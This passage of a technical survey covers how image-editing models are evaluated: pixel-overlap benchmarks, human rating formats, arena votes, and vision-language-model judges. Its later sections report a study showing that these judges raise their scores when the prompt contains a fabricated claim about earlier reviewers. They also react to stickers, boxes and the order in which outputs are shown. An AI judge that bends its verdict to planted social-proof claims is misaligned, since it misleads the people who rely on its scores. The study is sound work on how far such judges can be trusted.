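AugCLIP may also handle faint edits poorly, because the smallest sufficient shift ends exactly on the boundary, where the classifier does not distinguish source from target. An output like B might lie closer to that point than C does. The test's near-copies do not resolve this, because they contain no attempt at the edit.

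*Balancing Preservation and Modification* instead combines directional similarity in a crop around the edited object with pixel distance outside it, and adds checks on the object's size and position. In the test with the noisy copy and the fresh picture, this combination chose the good edit 87% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. The sum of CLIPScore and CLIP image similarity chose it 44% of the time.

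### Edits with one right answer

All these measures have difficulty with photographs because one instruction can have many acceptable results. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using drawings of simple shapes and instructions that have exactly one correct result, such as moving a triangle 50 pixels to the right. A program generates each drawing and its correct result. The test set has 1,920 problems covering 20 operations.

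The correct answer fixes the edit region, which is every pixel where the answer differs from the source. Let $c$ be the number of pixels in that region that the editor got right, $m$ the number it got wrong, and $d$ the number of pixels it damaged elsewhere. The score is an overlap measure:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{c}{c+m+d}$$

An unchanged copy has no correct pixels in the edit region, so it scores 0. Over-editing lowers the score through $d$. If an editor recolours a 1,000-pixel triangle perfectly but also changes 4,000 background pixels, it scores 20%.

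A pixel counts as correct if its colour is within a tolerance of the answer. The researchers measure colour difference as distance in the CIELAB colour space. A common rule of thumb is that differences up to 1 are invisible, those from 2 to 10 are visible at a glance, and larger ones make the colours look distinct. The researchers compute the overlap at every whole-number tolerance from 0 to 10 and average the results.

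Nano Banana 2 scored highest of the eleven editors, at 17.1%. GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%, the first Nano Banana 11.1%, Qwen-Image-Edit 6.7% and the older InstructPix2Pix 0.3%. Removing shapes was easiest, with a best score of 50.6%. No editor exceeded 17.5% on moving, rotating, reflecting, scaling or shearing a shape.

To measure over-editing directly, Xu and colleagues divided the number of pixels that changed by more than 5 colour units by the size of the edit region. A perfect edit gives a ratio of 1. The editors' median ratios ran from about 1 to 8 for the largest regions, at least 256 by 256 pixels, and from about 50 to 1,400 for regions smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

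Arithmetic explains much of the second range, even if editors are no less careful with small requests. Suppose an editor disturbs 5% of every canvas regardless of the request. If the edit region covers 0.1% of the canvas, the ratio is about 51, and if it covers 6%, the ratio is below 2. A ratio of 1,400 means that a large part of the canvas changed, but the low end of the range is compatible with a modest, constant disturbance. The result is bad for users either way, because the rest of the picture matters most when the request is small. Edit-GRPO's 1% filter removes these small requests.

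It is less clear how well these scores predict performance on photographs. They correlated strongly with scores on a companion test of chart editing ($R^2 = 0.91$), but charts are flat graphics too. An editor loses marks here for placing a shape two pixels out of place, though a person judging a photograph might not notice.

### How much of the damage is re-encoding noise

Some of the changed pixels may be harmless errors from the editor's autoencoder, which a colour tolerance should ignore.

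A rough conversion suggests that PaintBench's tolerance of 5 colour units removes most of this noise for a good autoencoder. The FLUX autoencoder's typical error, about 7 steps out of 255, is about 3 colour units on mid-grey. The early Stable Diffusion autoencoder's typical error is about 5.5 units, so it would often exceed the tolerance. Flat shapes are probably easier to compress than photographs, so the real errors may be smaller away from the edges.

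The overlap score is more sensitive to small colour errors because its average includes the strictest tolerances. Nano Banana 2 exactly reproduced 13.6% of the pixels it should have preserved when the drawing used standard colours, but only 0.9% when the colours were unusual. Yet its average overlap rose slightly, so exact matching seems to pick up colour shifts that hardly matter at looser tolerances. Noise cannot explain the low scores, though. An otherwise perfect editor with every pixel off by 3 units would fail at tolerances 0, 1 and 2 and pass at the other eight, for a score of 73%, while the best editor tested scored 17.1%.

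Running each autoencoder on the drawings without any edit would give a firmer answer. PaintBench's main results don't include this baseline, and outsiders could not run it for closed editors like Nano Banana.

Evidence from photographs supports the same conclusion. *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared changes inside and outside hand-drawn edit regions on MagicBrush. The average change inside was 2.3 times the change outside, and 7.7 times after a threshold removed weak differences. Much of the change outside was therefore faint. It was also scattered in small fragments, though some of it remained after the threshold was applied.

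Edit-GRPO reports a PSNR of 22.4 decibels for FLUX.1 Kontext outside the edit region, far below the 31.1 its autoencoder achieved on its developers' test images. If the autoencoder lost as much on Edit-GRPO's pictures, it would account for only about 13% of the squared error. The unchanged ratio is harder to interpret. Its threshold of 20 over three colour channels allows about 7 steps per channel, which is close to the autoencoder's typical error, so re-encoding alone could make many pixels count as changed.

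Raising the tolerance would remove more noise but would also miss real damage. A tint of 4 units across the whole street is visible at a glance by the rule of thumb, but PaintBench's count of changed pixels excludes it.

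## How human raters compare edits

Researchers test formulas and automatic judges against human ratings, which they collect in three main formats. Raters score each output separately on each quality, rank several outputs for the same request, or vote for one of two. The format, the exact question, and whether raters see the source all affect how an under-edit fares against an over-edit.

### A score for each quality

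In *IE-Critic-R1*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen people to rate nearly 4,000 edits made from 301 source images. The raters scored each edit on how well it matched the text, how well it stayed connected to the source, its visual quality and the overall result. They trained in person on examples of good and bad edits, and took a five-minute break every fifteen minutes.

Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers converted each score $X$ into $Z = (X-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that rater's own scores. Suppose a strict rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and a generous one averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1. A 6 from the strict rater and an 8 from the generous one both give $Z = 1$.

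Separate scores distinguish under-editing from over-editing. The faintly red car (B) would score lower on following the text instruction, while the red car with the altered face and re-lit street (D) would score lower on its connection to the source image. Only the overall score shows which of the two a rater prefers.

For the human ratings behind EditReward, Wu and colleagues collected 9,557 requests and produced twelve outputs for each with six editors. Trained raters gave seven of the twelve only two scores, one for instruction following and one for visual quality, each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (very good). Seven outputs make 21 pairs per request, so the dataset has over 200,000 pairs in total.

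In this scheme, under-editing and over-editing lower the same score. An edit gets a 4 only if it is "surgical and flawless". A 2 covers both a partly followed instruction and noticeable changes outside the area to be edited. B and D could therefore both get 2 for instruction following and 4 for visual quality, even though they failed in opposite ways. The unchanged copy (A) should get 1 and 4, because the guidelines list an unchanged image as a sign of failure. If the two scores are added, A gets 5 points out of 8, one less than B or D.

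The raters agreed moderately well. Wu and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Agreement between raters was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality. The paper calls this high reliability, but a common rule of thumb is that agreement should be at least 0.8, and that 0.667 is enough only for tentative conclusions. Fleiss' kappa, which counts a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 4, was lower, at 0.40 and 0.31. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably between neighbouring scores.

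It is unclear where the agreement figures for the training data come from. Wu and colleagues write that a single expert scored each training image, which leaves no second score to compare. They also describe random cross-checks during the work, which may have supplied the extra ratings.

People disagree about edits in other datasets too. In ImagenHub, an older benchmark, raters give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, and Wu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between raters.

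### Ranking several outputs

Ranking avoids the problem of some raters being stricter than others, because each rater only puts the outputs in order. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark this way. For each request, raters saw five outputs drawn at random from a pool made by eleven editors, which ranged from the older MagicBrush to GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana. They ranked the five on prompt following, on consistency (the paper's term for preservation) and on overall quality.

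Raters could put outputs of similar quality in the same tier. The ranking 3|12|45 means that output 3 was best, outputs 1 and 2 tied for second, and outputs 4 and 5 tied for last. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties, so this example gives eight of the ten possible pairs. The benchmark has 3,072 pairs: 944 for prompt following, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality.

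The four cars suggest why overall quality produced the most pairs. On prompt following, C and D would probably share the top tier, ahead of B and then A. On consistency, A, B and C might tie, with D alone below them. On overall quality, a rater could rank all four without ties. Under-edits rank low on prompt following and over-edits rank low on consistency, so the overall ranking shows which failure the rater minded more. A ranking doesn't record how far apart the tiers are, or whether even the best output was any good.

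Two experts ranked each group together, discussing what they saw until they agreed. To test this procedure, Luo and colleagues had four experts working alone and eight others working in four pairs rank the same set of samples. They then measured how often all four experts gave the same answer, and how often all four pairs did.

| Quality | Experts alone | Experts in pairs | Gain in percentage points |
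|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt following | 90.29% | 93.33% | 3.04 |
| Consistency | 82.88% | 95.00% | 12.12 |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% | 11.26 |

Luo and colleagues explain the gain on consistency by saying that a partner can point out a slightly distorted background that one person easily overlooks. This explanation fits the much smaller gain from discussion on prompt following, where raters know what to look for. Overall quality depends partly on consistency, so it should improve as well.

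But the study measured agreement, not how many changes the experts spotted. Pairs might also agree more often because the more confident partner wins the argument, or because combining two opinions averages out individual quirks. A test with small changes planted in known places would distinguish between these explanations.

The rates are also surprisingly high if they refer to complete rankings. There are 541 ways to sort five outputs into tiers, so four people working independently would rarely match exactly unless most groups were easy to rank. The rates may instead refer to agreement on pairs.

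Luo and colleagues justify having only one pair of experts rank each sample by showing that, on average, a single pair matched the majority view of all the pairs 98.7% of the time on prompt following, 99.6% on consistency and 97.1% overall. These figures are slightly inflated because each pair's own ranking counts towards the majority. Experts working alone also scored well on this measure, at 96.4% for consistency, so the evidence for having experts discuss their rankings comes mainly from the agreement rates in the table.

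### Another benchmark with the same name

Two benchmarks are called EditReward-Bench, one by Luo and colleagues and the other by Wu and colleagues. Wu's contains 500 groups of edits, which three experts scored on the same two four-point scales as the training data. The majority decided the final label. The researchers favoured groups whose edits had similar scores, to make the test harder.

Results on the two benchmarks are not comparable. Luo's version uses pairwise accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. Wu's version also includes groups of three and four outputs, and a scorer earns credit only if it gets every pair in the group right, so guessing gives about 14%. A result of 38% would be respectable on Wu's benchmark but worse than guessing on Luo's.

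### When overall quality comes first

Long and colleagues built MER-Bench with requests that combine two to five changes. For each request, five trained raters rated six outputs as good, medium or bad on how well they followed the request, on perceptual quality and on overall quality. The rating for following the request also covered over-editing. Raters marked an output medium for a minor shift in the background and bad for a major unrequested change.

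Five raters chose among three labels for each case. The majority decided the label, and experts reviewed any case where no three raters agreed. This check is weak because only a two-two-one split fails it, and raters who guessed at random would avoid that split 63% of the time. The majority label is also the same for a three-to-two vote as for a unanimous one, although a close vote may mean that people disagree about which failure is worse.

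Long and colleagues then sorted the outputs by overall quality and used the other two ratings only to break ties. The benchmark has 200 groups of two outputs, 200 of three and 200 of four. Each group of three has one good, one medium and one bad output. The groups of four add an output that differs from one of these only on the finer ratings.

Where an over-edit ranks in this sorting order depends on what "overall quality" means, and the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, raters refer to their other ratings before choosing an overall tier, so D would probably be rated lower for the altered face. The appendix calls the same rating "Overall Aesthetics" and tells raters to "judge solely based on the visual outcome". By that standard, A, C and D could all be good because each looks like a decent photograph, and the altered face would matter only as a tie-breaker. If raters followed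 the appendix, MER-Bench partly rewards attractive pictures, even those that ignore the request.

### One vote between two outputs

A single vote is the quickest format and the one that depends most on the question raters are asked. Four recent studies asked for the vote in different ways.

In *RAGE*, raters saw the source, the instruction and two outputs, and chose the output that better balanced the edit against preservation of the source. In *PICABench* (2025), raters also saw the source, but judged only which output matched the instruction more closely. In *CAMEO* (2026), raters saw the instruction and the two outputs, and chose the one that better satisfied the instruction while looking realistic. In *ATune* (2026), which is about retouching photographs rather than following instructions, raters were asked only "Which image is better?"

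The table gives the winners one would expect if raters answered each question literally.

| Question | C against D | B against D |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of edit and source (*RAGE*) | C | Depends on the rater |
| Closer match to the instruction (*PICABench*) | Nearly a tie | D |
| Instruction and realism, without the source (*CAMEO*) | Nearly a tie | D |
| Better image (*ATune*) | A matter of taste | A matter of taste |

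Only *RAGE* tells raters, in its question, to count the altered face against D. Raters answering the question in *PICABench* may notice the face and reasonably decide that it is irrelevant. Raters using the interface in *CAMEO* could see that the two outputs have different faces, but could not tell which face is the original.

Ties are hard to interpret in this format. Raters in *RAGE* chose "no preference" in 160 of 600 comparisons. Some may have seen no difference, while others may have been unable to decide whether an under-edit or an over-edit was worse. The win rate also depends on how ties are treated. On one of its two base models, the editor in *RAGE* won 50% of comparisons with a rival editor, DNAEdit, and lost 24%. Without the ties, as in *ATune*, the same votes would give it a win rate of 68%.

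### How public arenas work

The largest collections of human votes come from public websites. Arena, which many papers call LMArena, had recorded 32,025,912 image-editing votes on 64 models by 16 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). A user submits a request, sees the results from two unnamed models and picks one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names straight after the vote and counts only votes cast while they were hidden. This stops people from voting for a favourite company.

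Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo system used in chess. On the usual scale, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}},$$

where $R$ is a model's rating. The method finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Elo uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after each vote.

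In November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led Arena's editing table with 1,519 points, 35 more than GPT-Image-2.5 Flare. By the formula, voters should prefer Sunburst in about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Ratings from separate sites are therefore not comparable. Sunburst also leads Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, but with 1,181 points. That site combines public votes with votes from a panel of paid participants recruited through Prolific.

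With millions of votes, random error becomes small, and Arena publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. But the voting data it shares with researchers contain only the prompt, the outcome and the names of the two models. If a voter chose C over D, nobody can tell from these data whether the reason was the passer-by's face, the shade of red or the sharpness of the picture. A vote against B for being too faint and a vote against D for the damage are both recorded simply as losses.

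Other arenas name some criteria. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes Alibaba's AI Arena, which has over 200 evaluators and requires at least 10,000 comparisons per model. The arena's listed criteria are general image quality, subject accuracy, style and variety of viewpoint, none of which is specific to editing.

Careless or confused votes also affect the ratings. Arena removed about 15% of prompts from its text-to-image arena, including requests for videos and plain-text résumés. Strong models then gained points and weak ones lost them, because votes on meaningless comparisons are nearly random and pull all ratings towards the middle.

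Votes from people who miss a small change to the source can do more harm than that, because they need not be random. Suppose a share $n$ of voters notice the altered face in D and all of them choose C. Among the rest, C wins with probability $q$. C's total share of the vote is

$$n + (1-n)\,q.$$

If voters who miss the face choose at random, C still wins overall. But if D's new lighting makes it the prettier picture and C gets only 40% of these voters, C needs more than one voter in six to notice the face in order to win. Below that share, collecting more votes only makes the wrong result more certain.

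### Do voters notice small changes?

There is little direct evidence about how many voters notice damage caused by an edit. The experts in the study by Luo and colleagues had instructions to look for damage, and when they worked alone they still disagreed more about consistency than about prompt following. Ordinary voters have no such instructions, so they probably miss more. But someone who uploads a photograph of a friend to an arena may spot a changed face faster than an expert would.

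People can miss large changes between two pictures when a brief blank screen separates them, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Edit raters may have the same problem, since they look back and forth between images and have to remember each one, though this is an inference. If they do, an interface that switches between source and output in the same spot should help, because the changed parts would appear to flicker or move.

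Leaderboards give a rough indication of what voters reward. In GEditBench v2, Jiang and colleagues list the ratings of sixteen editors in the Artificial Analysis arena beside ratings from automatic judges. Voters ranked GPT Image 1.5 first, at 1,270 points, just ahead of Nano Banana Pro at 1,251. But on preservation, the researchers' own judge gave GPT Image 1.5 only 846 points, the second-lowest rating, and Nano Banana Pro 1,108. By the Elo formula, that judge would prefer Nano Banana Pro's preservation in about 82% of comparisons.

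The same pattern holds across the whole table. The editors' ranks in the arena correlate at 0.98 with their ranks on execution, 0.69 with their ranks on perceptual quality and 0.12 with their ranks on preservation. Voters seem to care most about execution, then about attractive pictures, and hardly at all about preserving the source image.

The table offers no good evidence that voters favour prettier pictures over better-preserved ones. Editors that carried out instructions well also tended to produce good-looking pictures, but they did not tend to preserve more of the source image. After adjusting for how well editors carried out instructions, the correlation with the arena ranking is about 0.37 for both perceptual quality and preservation. With only sixteen editors, either figure could be due to chance.

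The comparison does suggest that execution matters most to voters, but it has weaknesses. The arena and the benchmark used different requests, and the judges make mistakes. Some weak editors also get inflated preservation ratings because they change too little, and voters are right to mark them down. The data also can't separate voters who missed a change from voters who saw it and didn't mind. An experiment could separate them by asking people to vote between C and a copy of C with only the face altered, then repeating the vote with the face pointed out.

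Voters' oversights can affect automatic judges too, because some researchers treat arena rankings as correct. *GenArena* (2026), for example, uses Arena's ranking to represent human judgement when it compares ways of scoring edits. A judge could do very well on such a test without looking at preservation. In the table from Jiang and colleagues, the execution rating alone correlates with the human ranking at 0.98, while the combined rating, which includes preservation, correlates at 0.93.

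## Vision-language models as judges, and what they miss

Collecting human votes is too slow for testing every new editor, so many benchmarks use a general vision-language model as the judge. The model receives the pictures and a prompt explaining how to score them. Unlike the formulas, it can read the instruction and may infer that a red car on a wet road needs a red reflection.

Many researchers have copied or adapted the prompts that Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wrote for *VIEScore*, including the developers of EditScore.

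### How VIEScore scores one edit

VIEScore queries the judge twice about each edit and combines the answers:

1. The first query contains the source, the instruction and the output. The judge gives two marks from 0 to 10.
2. One mark is for editing success, which is execution. The other is for the "degree of overediting", a confusing name because 10 is the best mark. It means that the output is a minimal but effective edit, while 0 means that the scene is completely different from the source.
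3. The second query contains only the output. The judge gives one mark for naturalness and one for freedom from artefacts, again from 0 to 10.
4. A program takes the lower mark from each query and combines the two with a geometric mean.

In symbols,

$$SC = \min(\text{success}, \text{overediting}), \quad PQ = \min(\text{naturalness}, \text{artefacts}), \quad O = \sqrt{SC \times PQ}.$$

$SC$ is semantic consistency, which here covers both execution and preservation, and $PQ$ is perceptual quality. The table applies the formula to the four edits of the street photograph. The marks are invented and assume a judge that detects every flaw.

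| Output | Success | Overediting | SC | PQ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged copy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, faintly red car | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| C, red car and reflection | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| D, red car, altered face and street | 10 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The formula ranks C first and gives the unchanged copy 0. A plain average of the four marks would give the copy 7.5, only slightly less than B's 7.75. B and D tie because the minimum penalizes equal shortfalls in execution and preservation equally. The minimum also ignores the better mark, so D would still score 6 if its car were only half as red.

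This ranking depends on the judge noticing the altered face and the new lighting. If the judge overlooks both, D gets 10 for overediting and a final score of 9.5, which puts it above C. If the judge overlooks B's faint red paint, B gets 0. Ku and colleagues found that judges missed small changes and sometimes treated the two pictures as identical.

The second query doesn't include the source image, so it can't detect a change to a face that the first query missed, though it may detect a blue reflection under a red car.

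Luo and colleagues changed these prompts so that the judge explains its reasoning before giving marks, and the marks run from 0 to 25. Both changes helped a little. On overall quality, the wider range raised GPT-4.1's pairwise accuracy from 69.1% to 70.5% and GPT-5's from 73.0% to 75.5%, but extending the range to 30 lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy to 68.9%. Asking for reasons first added 1.0 point for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for GPT-5, whereas the much smaller judge in GEditBench v2 became less accurate when it had to explain its reasoning.

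### Execution is easier to judge than preservation

In 2025, Luo and colleagues used the adapted prompts to test six general models, none trained specifically to judge edits, on their own benchmark. The table gives the models' pairwise accuracy.

| Judge | Execution | Preservation | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
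| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.8% | 37.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 32.5% | 43.2% |

Every model was less accurate on preservation than on execution, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Luo and colleagues explain that judging preservation requires comparing two images in detail. A judge can often check execution from the output alone, for example by looking for a red car. The human experts in the same study also agreed less often about preservation when they worked alone, so it is probably harder for anyone to judge. Attention maps suggest that some judges also do worse because they make little use of the source image. Developers of trained reward models try to correct this.

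The gap depends on the kind of edit. For GPT-5 it was 17 points when the instruction was to add, remove or replace an object, but only 5 points for changes of appearance such as colour and style.

*Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures judges' mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. Its test set, FIRM-Bench, has 301 edits that experts scored for execution and 256 that they scored for preservation, all from 1 to 5.

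| Judge | Error on execution | Error on preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 |

The researchers chose edits so that each expert score from 1 to 5 was about equally common. Always giving a 3 would therefore produce an error of about 1.2. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model did hardly better than that on preservation. Gemini 3 Pro judged preservation almost as well as execution, so the gap between the two isn't inevitable.

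A judge can have a large error and still rank edits correctly. If it gave every edit exactly one mark too many, its error would be 1, but it would still put every pair in the right order. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues think the Qwen3-VL judges are too generous because they overlook minor changes. Their evidence is that these judges gave higher rewards during training than a specialised reward model did. This is only suggestive, because each scorer was used to train a separate copy of the editor, and the copies may have produced different pictures.

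They also observed that, when judging an edit, models often miss details that they can identify when asked only to describe the differences. If so, part of the problem is the prompt. The two-step procedure in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* should help because it begins with a written list of differences.

### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 32.5% on preservation, but it may have often given both pictures the same score. Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the output that people preferred gets the strictly higher score. They removed pairs that people had rated as ties, so every tie by the judge counts as an error. The low result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model preferred damaged pictures.

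Suppose a judge ties half of the pairs and orders 65% of the others as people do. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is $0.5 \times 65\% = 32.5\%$, the same as that of a judge that never ties and orders 67.5% of the pairs wrongly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy only if it never produces ties.

Ties are likely on preservation, because a judge that misses small changes in both images will probably give both the top score. The paper describes Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 43.5% as worse than random chance, but without the number of ties, we can't tell whether the model's preferences were worse than random. This matters when a judge supplies rewards, because a tie gives the editing model nothing to learn from that pair, while a reversed preference trains it to change what it should preserve.

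### Newer judges are much better

In *PreserveReward*, Li and colleagues tested twelve more recent general models in November 2026, on preservation only. They used the preservation pairs from Luo's benchmark and EditReward-Compass, and pairs derived from human scores in the EBench-18K dataset.

| Judge | Luo's benchmark | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
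| GPT-6-Sol | 79.0% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 75.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 73.6% | 67.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.3% | 77.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.6% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.0% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 53.6% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 44.9% | 52.7% | 61.8% |
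| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.8% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

On Luo's benchmark, the top score for a general judge rose from 66.9% (GPT-5) to 82.7% in about a year, and the top score for an open model rose from 43.5% to 76.9%. Differences in prompts may account for some of the gain, but the 2025 finding that open general models cannot judge preservation no longer holds for the strongest of them. It still holds for small models, which matters because training an editor requires scores for thousands of outputs, and large models are slow and expensive to query.

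Model size is a poor guide to accuracy as a judge. Qwen3.8-27B equals the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on Luo's benchmark, but not on the other two. Rankings also change between benchmarks. MiniMax-M3 beats Kimi-K3 on EditReward-Compass but falls 15 points behind it on EBench-18K.

Even GPT-6.1-Sol reached only 68.6% on "dynamic manipulation" in EditReward-Compass, compared with 84.4% on general edits. If that category consists mainly of changes in pose and motion, the lower score is unsurprising, because the judge has to compare things that have moved.

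The scoring rule differs slightly here. If people rated two edits as equal, a judge is correct only if its own scores differ by less than 0.00001. Tied scores from a judge therefore count as errors on most pairs, but as correct on the few that people rated equal. The low figures for small models on Luo's benchmark could again partly reflect ties.

### Testing judges with irrelevant cues

High agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is responding to the edit. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested this by varying cues that should make no difference and measuring whether the scores changed. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a vision-language model.) Their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, appeared in October 2026 and contains 13 cues, which enter the process at four points, and 1,196 real edits from five older benchmarks.

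| Where the cue enters | Cues |
|---|---|
| Order of display | Swapping the two outputs |
| Judge's prompt | A claim that earlier reviewers liked the edit; the name of the editor |
| Output picture | 20% more saturation; 20% more brightness; a warm, sharpened filter; a black border; a faint watermark; a band of text |
| Around or away from the edited area | A red box around it; a magnified inset of it; a caption repeating the instruction; an unrelated sticker elsewhere |

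Ten of these cues alter the picture, so Huang and colleagues had to check that the cues did not alter the quality of the edit. They used SSIM to describe how much each picture changed, but not to reject any. People and three vision-language models, called validators, did the checking.

The validators compared each edit with and without the cue, on 110 images per cue. They also compared edits with a sham version, which the researchers had only re-saved as a high-quality JPEG. The magnified inset was the only cue that failed significantly more often than the sham. To test whether the validators could detect real damage, the researchers blurred the edited area or blended it back towards the source. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught most of the edits that were blended fully back and about half of those blended a quarter of the way back. GPT-4o-mini caught most of the blurred edits but almost none of the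 blended ones, so its approval is weak evidence that an edit still follows the instruction.

People checked 30 examples of each cue and answered "No", "Slightly" or "Yes" to whether the cue changed how well the edit had been done. Only "Yes" counted as a failure. The inset failed in 2 of its 30 examples. Counting "Slightly" as well would have raised this to 11, compared with none for the sham. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the inset as a borderline case and leave it out of their totals. A second person labelled 60 of the examples and agreed with the first on 98.3% of them, although both knew what the study was trying to show.

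The researchers then tested five judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, and GPT-4o using VIEScore's rubric. Each scored edits from 1 to 10 for instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation.

Judges' scores also vary without any meaningful change in the input, so the study needed two noise floors. The first is how much a judge's scores change between the original and the sham, which is the same file re-saved. The second is how much they change when the judge gets the same question twice, which the study measured on 200 edits. The judges differed greatly. On detail preservation, re-saving the file changed Kimi K2.5's score by about 0.3 points on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by about 1.7.

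A cue's effect counted as above noise if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval exceeded both noise floors. The researchers set each floor at the 20th percentile of its resampled values, slightly below the typical noise, which makes the test a little easier to pass. Excluding the inset, each quality had 55 combinations of cue and judge. About half passed on instruction adherence, 34 on editing quality and 32 on detail preservation. Extra saturation did not pass for any judge on any quality.

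The direction of score changes matters as well as their size, because random changes mostly cancel out in the average, whereas a bias shifts it one way. The sticker moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's preservation score by 1.8 points in either direction, hardly more than re-saving did, but it lowered the average by 1.5 points. The sham left the judges' combined score almost unchanged.

### A fabricated majority

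The clearest evidence of bias comes from adding a sentence about nonexistent reviewers to the prompt for scoring single edits. When the judges read that "previous reviewers rated this edit very highly," all five raised all three scores, by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, even though the pictures were unchanged.

The effect was larger when judges chose between two outputs and were given an invented claim that 90% of human evaluators had preferred one of them. The judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when the claim named the output people had actually rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it named the one they had preferred.

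Few evaluators would put such a sentence in a prompt by accident, but the size of its effect suggests that many of the judge's decisions rest on weak visual evidence. A judge with firm evidence of which car was red and whose face had changed should be little affected by other people's opinions. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because the median of their standardised scores still rose.

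### Does a sticker leave preservation unchanged?

The sticker covers at most 4% of the picture and sits outside the edited area. It lowered scores more than any of the six cues applied to the whole picture did. The table gives the average change in points.

| Judge | Instruction adherence | Editing quality | Detail preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.76 | −1.06 | −1.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.46 |
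| Qwen3.5-Plus | −1.04 | −1.26 | −1.43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.99 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | −0.63 | −0.82 | −0.45 |

An editor that turned the car red and also put a cartoon star on a shop window would be over-editing, and a good judge should lower its preservation score. On this view, GPT-5.5's larger deduction is more sensible than VIEScore's, which is less than half a point. Huang and colleagues instead present these deductions as sensitivity to an irrelevant cue.

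The checks are inconclusive. Human checkers were told to ignore extra stickers and consider only the requested edit. If the instruction was to remove a car and the car was still gone, the right answer was "No" even if overlays covered the picture. The validators did have to consider detail preservation, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 98% of the stickers as a validator. As a judge, the same model deducted 1.46 points for preservation, so at least one of those answers must be wrong.

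Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their checks "focus on the requested edit", and that people would have to rate both versions on the judges' own rubric to separate bias from a legitimate penalty. Until someone collects those ratings, the drop in preservation scores is poor evidence of bias. The same objection applies to the watermark, the border and the band of text.

The drop in instruction adherence is harder to justify, because a sticker on a window doesn't affect whether the car is red. Kimi K2.5 and VIEScore lowered the instruction adherence score more than the preservation score. These judges apparently detected a problem but deducted points from the wrong score. An evaluator who relied on their separate scores would mistake over-editing for under-editing.

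Agreement with human rankings is a fairer test. Adding the same kind of sticker to every output in a group should lower all their scores by roughly the same amount and leave their order unchanged, whether or not the sticker counts as damage. Huang and colleagues measured agreement on edits with human scores, and 33 of the 34 significant changes were decreases. The box, the caption and the sticker produced 16 of them. The red box, which only marks where the edit is, lowered agreement most consistently. With VIEScore, it reduced the correlation with human scores by 0.14 on one benchmark and 0.21 on another. People who draw boxes to help a judge find the edit should first check whether the boxes improve its agreement with human scores.

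### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two outputs should choose the same one whichever comes first. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping the order in 616 pairs. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its decisions after the swap, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question in the same order. All five judges reversed more decisions after a swap than on repetition, where reversals ranged from 1.0% to 10.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most consistent after a swap, with matching answers for 90% of pairs, although it was the noisiest judge when scoring edits one at a time. A sixth model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% of its decisions after a swap and 1.2% on repetition.

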